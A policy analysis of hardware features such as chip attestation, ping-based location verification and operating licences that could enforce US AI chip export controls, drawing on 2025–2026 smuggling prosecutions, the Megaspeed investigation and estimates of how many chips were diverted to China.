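# Hardware features needed to enforce AI chip export controls against diversion and smuggling

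## AI chip export controls and the hardware features proposed to enforce them

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in training and running a large AI model. Export controls mainly target graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes these from gaming GPUs by their massive parallel processing, high memory bandwidth and dedicated AI circuitry. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of data-centre GPUs to China and a number of other countries. Many have still reached China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. US officials have few ways to track chips after their first sale abroad, and since 2023 several research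 groups have proposed building features into the chips that would help officials track them.

Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro mount several AI chips, commonly eight, in a single machine. Data-centre operators link hundreds or thousands of these machines over a fast network into a cluster and spread one training run across the cluster. A diverted chip therefore usually crosses the border inside a server, and a buyer who wants to train a leading model needs thousands of chips and a building with enough power and cooling to run them.

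### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, and it sorts goods by classification number. Number 3A090 covers the advanced chips. Number 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), so a chip remains controlled inside a server. A seller needs an export licence from BIS to send goods in either category to a restricted destination. Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. Smuggling is deliberately concealed diversion.

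The original rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applied its chip controls only to China, with a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement, which by then covered China and Macau, to the rest of Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China) and to many countries on two other lists. It also tied the requirement to companies as well as destinations, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence, as does a sale to the parent in Beijing.

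In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters then asked whether the older license requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese companies still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that it did.

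BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, opened a lawful route into China for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips by moving them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised remote users out, and an independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment before export. The laboratory may test a sample of each batch, and it checks only performance, so its tests don't help establish where the chips end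 up.

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubted that anyone could audit such conditions inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. They also reported an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s. Much of the restriction ended up coming from Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter and then stopped shipping without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for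 large-scale imports.

Before 2026, an H200 found in Shanghai was almost certainly there unlawfully. Now it may have been sold under license, and officials can tell it from a smuggled chip only if they have a record of which individual chips went to whom. For chips above the January ceiling, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, presence in China is still strong evidence of diversion.

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers remote use of chips. In force since 19 November, it requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million,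 or about 570 chips at the January ceiling. An operator that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to carry an unacceptable risk of diversion. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt, subject to reporting. A chip in Malaysia can therefore be at its declared location and still be in breach because of who is renting it.

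### Where the exporter loses sight of the chip

Nvidia designs the H200 in California, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A server maker installs the chip in a machine and sells the machine to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to the company that will use it. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that each of these transactions creates an opening for smuggling. Because the chips are made abroad, US law enforcement also has little chance to notice a diversion or step in.

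Each seller in the supply chain usually has records only on its own customer. Nvidia knows the server maker and may know the distributor, but from the first resale onward, what it knows about the chip's location depends on what buyers choose to report. A shell company (a firm with little real business that hides who is buying) reports whatever lets the shipments continue. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips into China through routes including university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

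BIS sees little more than the exporter does. Its leads come from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, which are visits by officials to confirm that an item is where it should be. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that once chips have gone overseas, the agency has no idea which ones to investigate first. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities hid tracking devices in the packaging of selected server shipments and sometimes inside the servers. This can work for a shipment already under suspicion, but it is hardly practical for all chip exports.

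Much of this gap is in the paperwork. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), another Washington think tank, proposed that BIS require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. Honest firms would then leave a continuous record, but a dishonest firm could still file a false notice. The proposed hardware features would let someone check the notice against the chip. However, Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that signal-based checks give limited visibility during shipping and warehousing. A chip in a crate has no power and cannot respond, so most of the chain of sale is over before any feature on the chip can report anything.

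### Four features

Device identity consists of a secret key unique to each chip and a certificate from the maker, which together let the chip prove which one it is. The key also makes attestation possible, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs that can be checked remotely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares this with mobile phones. Every phone has its own identification number, and a network can refuse phones listed as stolen. The equivalent for AI chips would be a registry that lists each chip's identifier, its buyer and the place where it should be running.

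Location verification means any method of checking where a chip is after export, from a site visit to a radio signal. Satellite positioning is precise to within 3 to 100 metres, but IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake it. Most proposals therefore rely on timing, an approach usually called ping-based or delay-based location verification. A landmark server, meaning a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip's holder can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The method locates a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, which is often enough to tell one country from another.

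An operating licence is a signed permission with an expiry date, without which the chip stops or slows down. It is separate from the export licence, which is a legal document. IAPS discusses a similar measure, "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location, much as some printer cartridges work only in printers from the same region. A milder version slows the chip's data exchange with neighbouring chips. Such a chip could still run small jobs but would work poorly in a training cluster.

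Tamper resistance is how hard it is to alter a chip or extract its secrets. The other three features depend on it because a smuggler can work on a chip in private for as long as necessary. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key used in timing checks, then use it to answer those checks from somewhere other than the chip's location. They suggest identifying chips by measurable quirks of their hardware instead, and in small-scale tests their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. Tamper evidence is a weaker protection that leaves marks or signals showing an inspector that someone has tried to tamper with the chip. Designers most fear a class break, in which an attack that works on one chip can be repeated cheaply on every chip of the same design.

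### Detecting, deterring, denying

These features serve three different aims, and much of the quarrel over them comes from running the aims together.

Device identity and location verification only produce leads about possible diversion, such as a chip that has stopped responding, or one declared to be in Osaka that replies too slowly to be there. Avellar states explicitly that this kind of verification finds violations but does not enforce compliance on its own. If nobody opens an investigation, the smuggled chip keeps running.

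A check that smugglers can defeat can still deter them, because defeating it takes money and skilled people, and the check raises their chance of getting caught. Feldgoise expects some smugglers to give up for this reason but thinks the number can't be known. That seems right, since a shipment nobody attempted leaves no record.

Denial makes a diverted chip useless to whoever holds it, and only an operating licence or a region lock does this. It does not depend on an overworked agency following up a lead, but its errors do more harm. CSIS observes that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that the largest operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that stops reporting is a poor sign of diversion. A false alarm leads to a few emails under a detection scheme, but under a denial scheme it can shut down a paying customer in a friendly country.

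These features can also reduce buyers' trust. CSIS cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a device backed by the US National Security Agency that gave the government access to encryption keys and gave foreign competitors an easy selling point. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, including both location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed. Even a feature that only reports a chip's location can therefore lose some buyers' trust, although a chip that cannot lock its owner out is easier to sell.

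### Where the proposals came from

A 2023 working paper from the research organisation RAND, by Kulp and colleagues, suggested limiting the data links between chips. Shavit and Baker separately argued that year for a central chip registry. In 2024, Aarne and colleagues set out operating licences and location verification in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS. IAPS's location paper followed that year and argued for using timing to verify location, because this probably needs new software but no new hardware.

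IAPS also noted that showing a chip is not in a forbidden country is much easier than finding it anywhere on Earth, and thought the easier feature worth adding as soon as possible. In 2025 CNAS recommended the same feature, in the form of software that an owner could use to prove that a chip is outside China, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, took up the idea. These proposals predate the licensed H200 sales and the remote-access rule. Proof that a chip is outside China cannot help enforce limits on chips that may lawfully be in China, or on chips in Malaysia that a Chinese customer uses remotely.

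The early papers also acknowledged that the features needed depend on who is cheating. IAPS judged satellite positioning adequate against a company that badly fears exposure, but inadequate against anyone with a real incentive to cheat. It thought timing combined with a registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most adversaries short of a state. A shell-company buyer may have forged invoices but no engineers, while a well-funded smuggling ring can hire them. A complicit importing government, one that knowingly lets diverted chips enter, leave or stay, or obstructs checks on them, can turn inspectors away and assign a national laboratory to work on the chip. Under BIS's November rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter licensing, which no chip feature can impose. The remaining question is which features suffice against each of these adversaries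 for each of the three aims.

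## Court cases, investigations and estimates: who diverts chips, and with what resources

Most public knowledge of chip diversion comes from cases in which someone was caught. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five US prosecutions. A buyer that looked legitimate, a stop in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods recur across the cases. Alan Hao Hsu, Hsu's company Hao Global and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun have been convicted after pleading guilty. Their pleas do not establish the guilt of the other defendants, and the claims about those defendants below are prosecutors' allegations.

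### The servers tied to Super Micro

The largest case became public on 19 March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names three defendants: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a US server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the server maker, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case involves two of its employees and a contractor. The company is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

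According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers in its own name. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China, though nobody had an export licence for those shipments. They also say the defendants and Company-1's executives wrote false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

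Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and most headlines cite this purchase total. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also say that "massive quantities" went over the whole period, but don't give a total.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. The indictment, as summarised in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), alleges that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for what it was buying. The indictment also alleges that the group filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers that had already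 left for an audit in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

This trick works only if the inspector identifies a server by its sticker. A replica has no secret key, so it cannot sign a challenge to prove its identity. An inspector who switched on a handful of machines and tested each chip this way would have found the fraud within the hour. But the inspector would have to insist on power and a connection, and a holder can always say that the data centre isn't ready yet.

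Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

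### Buyers inside the United States

Company-1 bought its servers as exports, so its name appeared on the shipping papers. In two other cases, the buyer was an American company, and the sale looked domestic to the seller.

In Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation run from Houston, Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Department of Justice says that between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The US Attorney said at a press conference that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" and that more than $50 million in wire transfers with ties to China had paid for the scheme (KEDT, 2025).

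The Wire China traced one of those payments through the court documents. On 15 January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid the same sum to the server maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order, so Hsu's company needed little money of its own to place it. The order was for 300 baseboards, each carrying eight GPUs, for a total of 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split it into three transactions, starting with 32 boards.

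After buying the chips, the ring relabelled them with the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and shipped them with papers that misdescribed the goods and hid who would receive them, according to FedAgent's *Law Enforcement Busts $160M AI Chip Smuggling Ring*. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs and arrested two businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) distinguishes their position from Hsu's: prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate export law and Gong with conspiring to smuggle. Prosecutors allege that both men worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and, according to Axios (2025), of an AI company based in China.

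The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) sets out the charges in a second case, in Florida, against four people who allegedly bought Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never sold any real estate. One of the four ran an Alabama electronics business that supplied the chips. The group allegedly wrote fake contracts, lied about where the chips were going, and sent 400 A100s (an older Nvidia chip) to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The alleged funding was $3.89 million in transfers from China, far less than the value of Company-1's purchases.

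A third case may belong here. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on a three-count indictment involving servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Companies can also take the same first step legally. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia.

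Most proposals for a chip registry would register a chip when it is exported. Such a registry would not have included the chips that Hao Global bought in the United States, because the smugglers weren't going to declare the export. It would cover these chips only if it also recorded domestic sales, or if every chip had to check in regardless of where its maker first sold it.

### An order that failed

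Paper checks sometimes work. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes charges brought in March 2026 against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. In October 2023 English, claiming to act for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware firm for about $170 million, including 600 with a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 sent more than $20 million as part payment.

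A compliance review followed. English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chip's maker ran its own review in February but could not confirm the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April, English tried to order 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, but that order also failed.

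Judging by its text messages, the group put little effort into the disguise. When Kelly said that the seller wanted more detail about English's company, its customers and its revenue, English replied that the answers had been faked weeks earlier. Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message to potential partners, and added that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them.

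Two companies stopped this order by asking ordinary questions about the customer. Similar questions did not stop Company-1, which allegedly had a member of the seller's board working to clear its orders. Customer checks probably stop mostly buyers who have neither inside help nor patience, and the buyers who get through are probably better organised.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips). The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into it, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), and US authorities say that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. No US prosecutor has announced charges against Megaspeed.

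The best-known figure in the Megaspeed case, $13.3 billion, comes from internal documents reviewed by Reuters, which record 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 for Nvidia hardware and the data centres to run it. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the sum includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is well above the value of what Megaspeed could have bought or sold. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences. The documents do not show any hardware reaching China.

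The records repeatedly list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, as a paying customer. Two entries from March 2025 record $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for another 440, both under an agreement to supply computing power until 2028. Under such an agreement, the customer uses chips in a data centre abroad and never takes possession of them. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) notes that earlier US rules did not fully cover this arrangement. November's remote-access rule now fully covers it.

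Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix recorded orders with Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023. One order was for 2,248 servers with H200 chips. An agreement with Apex covers exactly 2,248 "computing modules", so Speedmatrix may well have bought those servers to serve Alibaba, although the matching number doesn't prove it. Another order, from July 2025, was for $804 million worth of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Nvidia had reportedly stopped selling to Megaspeed the month before. If Aivres delivered, ending those sales did not cut Megaspeed off from Nvidia's chips. Nvidia now says it is completing its review of Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

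Whether any of this was illegal at the time depends largely on who owned Megaspeed. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence for the chips since November 2023 (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Megaspeed therefore needed one if it belonged to a Chinese parent, but if it was truly Singaporean, it could buy chips and rent them to Alibaba with few restrictions. Kondi found a network of ultimate owners who "may" have ties to China, but has not settled the question of ownership.

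The claims about a state role are weaker still. The Star's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) repeats a New York Times report that US authorities had concluded that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Reuters could not verify this, and China calls the accusations groundless. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Times also traced nearly 400 Nvidia servers to firms with ties to Huang.

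On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Selling them goods covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, and notes that BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with all applicable laws and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

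If the chips are in the Malaysian data centres that Megaspeed leased, they would all pass a location check, because the suspicion is only about the owner and the tenant.

### What trade records add

Court cases cover only the diversion that prosecutors pursued. *Covert Compute*, Kondi's study for the Washington research group C4ADS, instead uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, all of which anyone can obtain or buy. It describes three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips "likely" reach users in China.

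The first is direct purchase. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies with no evident credentials. Most of the institutions have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The second is transshipment. C4ADS identified 50 shipments, worth a total of about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. The third is opaque ownership, with Megaspeed as the example.

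These amounts are much smaller than those in the court cases. The hardware that prosecutors allege the Super Micro-linked group moved in about three weeks of spring 2025 was worth 38 times as much as all the hardware C4ADS found in three years of trade data. The gap arises because C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in a document, and trade data identify a shipment as restricted GPUs only if someone declared it that way. Hsu's ring misdescribed its goods, and Company-1 shipped in unmarked boxes. A search of customs entries therefore finds the least careful exporters, or those who saw no reason to hide. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the volume.

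A trade record shows that a declared item left one port for another, but not who used the server, whether the person who filed the entry knew of the US restriction, or whether the description was true. Records from 2026 onward also don't distinguish smuggled H200s from licensed ones. The procurement records document only 56 chips, far fewer than the number of shipments in the trade records, but they are stronger evidence of who uses the chips because they name a final user.

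### How many chips

The estimated 450,000-plus chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 are equivalent to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Tavenner explains that such estimates start from indictments and investigative journalism, which have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. The combined volume of these schemes is a minimum for the total, which researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated by building statistical models on those reports.

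The total amount of smuggling is hard to estimate from the minimum that investigators have found. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% is under water. The total would be twice what investigators have found in the first case and ten times as much in the second. Nobody has measured the hidden share, because nobody has checked a random sample of exported chips. Officials inspect where they already suspect smuggling, so their findings are weak evidence about the rest.

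Even in the known cases, the number of chips is hard to estimate because the documents mostly give dollar values, so the result depends on the price assumed. Megaspeed's recorded orders imply about $244,000 for a server with H100s or H200s, or about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the $510 million that prosecutors specify in the Super Micro-linked case is about 17,000 chips, and the full $2.5 billion is about 82,000, or fewer if many of the servers held the more expensive Blackwell chips. Hsu's $160 million is about 7,000 chips at the lower price of the Lenovo order, and some of those never left the country. The Florida group adds 400. Together, these cases involve roughly 24,000 to 90,000 chips.

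As a rough illustration, applying Feldgoise's two multipliers to that range gives between 48,000 chips (the low count doubled) and 900,000 (the high count times ten). The figure of 450,000 falls well within that span, but so would many others. CNAS also gave a wide range in 2025, estimating that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

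A single judgement about Megaspeed can change the estimate substantially. Kondi cites press reports that it imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, which at H100 prices would be around 150,000 chips. Assuming that half of them went to China adds 75,000 to the count of known diverted chips, and far more after scaling up, while counting only what the documents prove adds none.

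The estimates support the claim that smuggling is large, probably at least tens of thousands of chips a year, but they support little else. They cannot show whether a new measure has cut smuggling by a third. Regular check-ins from registered chips would help measure smuggling as well as enforce the controls. The number of chips that never respond would be an upper limit on how many registered chips could have been diverted, which researchers currently lack.

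### The adversaries and their means

The cases suggest four kinds of adversary, which often work together. The table's entries for smugglers and shell companies are based mainly on the court documents. The entries for the final buyer and the complicit government are largely inferred from what such buyers and governments control.

| | Money | Technical skill | Time alone with the chip | Control of premises and networks | Exposure to punishment |
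|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars per scheme, mostly from customers | Logistics, forgery, relabelling; could hire engineers | Days to weeks, usually with the chip switched off | Rented warehouses, no lasting network | Long prison terms within reach of US courts, little outside it |
| Shell-company buyer | Almost none of its own | Paperwork | None to a few months | Leased space, sometimes on paper only | Blacklisting costs it little; its owners risk arrest |
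| Final buyer in China | Enough for thousands of chips and a data centre | Data-centre engineers, and state laboratories if the state helps | The working life of the chip | Full control of building and local network | Blacklisting; arrest mainly when staff travel |
| Complicit importing government | A national budget | National laboratories, where they exist | As long as it wants | Legal power over sites, customs and telecoms | Trade and licensing penalties, no criminal court |

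In the Super Micro-linked, Florida and Thai cases, prosecutors describe no attack on a chip. The smugglers used forms, stickers, boxes and a hair dryer. They had no reason to tamper with the chips, which did not report anything to anyone, so these cases are not evidence that smugglers lack the ability to do more. One per cent of Company-1's purchases is $25 million, which would pay for many engineers to work on defeating a chip feature that blocked the trade.

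The court record is also a biased sample. It contains people whom US agents could arrest, who bought from American firms and who left text messages behind. A ring that operates entirely outside the United States and keeps its communications secret is less likely to appear, so the skill listed in the smuggler's row is better read as a minimum.

The largest scheme got its strength from insiders at the seller. Liaw allegedly used a senior position to get holds lifted, and Chang allegedly used one to choose an auditor. The table has no column for this kind of access. It matters for hardware controls too, because somebody has to keep the registry, record which chip went to whom and decide which alarms to dismiss. If an insider at the server maker can do those things, a secure key in every chip will do little to prevent diversion.

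Shell companies are the easiest of the four to replace. Hao Global had almost nothing to lose and faces only a fine and probation, and English moved on to a second Thai company when the first order failed. The people behind shell companies can go to prison. Each defendant in the Super Micro-linked case faces up to 20 years on the export-control count alone, and FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* gives Hsu's maximum sentence as ten years.

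The final buyer has the most time and, usually, the least to fear. It holds the chip for years and controls the power, cooling and local network, so it can decide what the chip may connect to. A company training a large model is vulnerable because of its size: it needs all its chips to keep working together, so it is sensitive to anything that fails across a whole cluster. The universities in the C4ADS records are less exposed, since a purchase of a few dozen chips is easy to hide in any server room. Many of these buyers have links to the state, but neither C4ADS nor the court documents show a Chinese state laboratory working to defeat a protection on a diverted chip. A designer can still reasonably assume that threat, given what such a laboratory could do and how much China wants the chips.

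### What importing governments have done

Diverted chips have passed through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and India. An importing government is complicit only if it knows about particular shipments and lets them through. It may instead lack the laws or staff to stop the traffic, or have both and not care enough to use them.

In February 2025 Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would end up with the servers they bought. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, but lying to the supplier is a crime under its own law. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced US AI chips. Before then, someone could break US law by sending such a chip on from Malaysia without needing Malaysia's permission.

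Both steps came after years of trade in restricted chips, and in late 2025 Company-1 was still filling warehouses somewhere in Southeast Asia with replicas. This is consistent with either weak enforcement or indifference. Data centres bring investment, and Megaspeed's records include an agreement with one Malaysian operator worth $897 million over seven years. A government with that much to gain has a reason not to scrutinise tenants closely. However, that motive doesn't show what officials knew, and none of the Justice Department's accounts of the Super Micro-linked, Florida and Thai cases accuses an official of a transit country of wrongdoing.

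US measures also don't establish whether any government took part in diversion. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries rests on a finding about risk in a country, and the blacklisting of Megaspeed rests on a finding about risk in a company. BIS can make either finding without deciding that a government was involved. C4ADS blames gaps in enforcement and in coordination between jurisdictions, and recommends that BIS work more closely with regional partners, which suggests it does not think those partners are complicit.

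The case against China is stronger. Public institutions there bought restricted chips, and C4ADS found the purchases in government records, so at least some officials could have known. China has no obligation to enforce American export law and little reason to. Beijing can also control large declared imports when it chooses, as its hold on lawful H200s in Hong Kong shows, although finding undeclared servers is harder. None of this proves that the state directs the smuggling. Whether it does hardly matters for chip design, because designers of a feature meant to work inside China have to assume that the authorities will not let US inspectors in and may help the chips' owner.

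The assumption should be milder for the transit countries. Their governments have so far been slow and sometimes inattentive, which is a problem for any plan that relies on local police to follow up every alarm. But a government that has brought fraud charges or introduced permits could plausibly be persuaded to let an inspector visit a data centre. Unlike in Shenzhen, a chip that fails to respond in Johor could therefore lead to an inspection.

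## Deployed systems: device identity and Nvidia's tracking software

Officials can follow up on a chip that fails to report only if each chip can prove its identity and someone keeps a list of the chips that should be reporting. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can already prove their identity through a process called attestation, although Nvidia built it for another purpose. Its documentation presents attestation mainly as a way for customers to check, before sending private data to a rented GPU, that the GPU is real and that nobody has altered its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip.

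### How a chip proves its identity

Device identity relies on pairs of matching keys. A private key makes signatures, a public key checks them, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. During manufacture, the maker sets a different private key in each chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. The maker also issues a certificate, a short file that contains the chip's public key and carries the maker's own signature. A check then takes four steps:

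1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* shows this step with a nonce of 32 bytes. That allows 2^256 possible values, so the chip's holder cannot have recorded the right reply in advance.
2. The chip measures its firmware by computing a short fingerprint of the code, which changes if anyone alters any part of it.
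3. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate against the maker's public key, the signature against the chip's public key, and the measurements against the maker's list of correct values.

A party other than the chip's maker can verify the evidence a chip produces. Intel's Trust Authority service can check evidence from an Nvidia GPU, but it has to get the correct firmware values and the current status of each certificate from Nvidia. The status matters because a maker can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked. BIS could run its own checks in the same way, but it would also depend on Nvidia for the firmware values and certificate status.

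If nobody has extracted the key, a valid reply proves that a genuine chip with this identity was running known firmware at some point after the verifier sent the nonce. It does not prove where the chip is, who is using it or whether the original buyer still has it. A server that Company-1 declared in Southeast Asia and then sent to Shenzhen would give a valid reply from either place.

Google Cloud's tool can save the chip's evidence in a file for someone to verify later, so an inspector could bring a fresh nonce to a data centre with no outside connection and leave with the signed replies. The inspector would have to watch the machines produce them, since a file alone doesn't show which building it came from.

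### A registry and its silent chips

The maker is in the best position to start a chip registry. It issues a certificate for every chip, so it can list them all, including those first sold inside the United States.

Once the list exists, even a valid reply can reveal a false or outdated ownership record. If a chip registered to a company in Osaka starts replying through the account of a company in Jakarta, it has changed hands without notice. If two companies claim the same chip, at least one has false paperwork.

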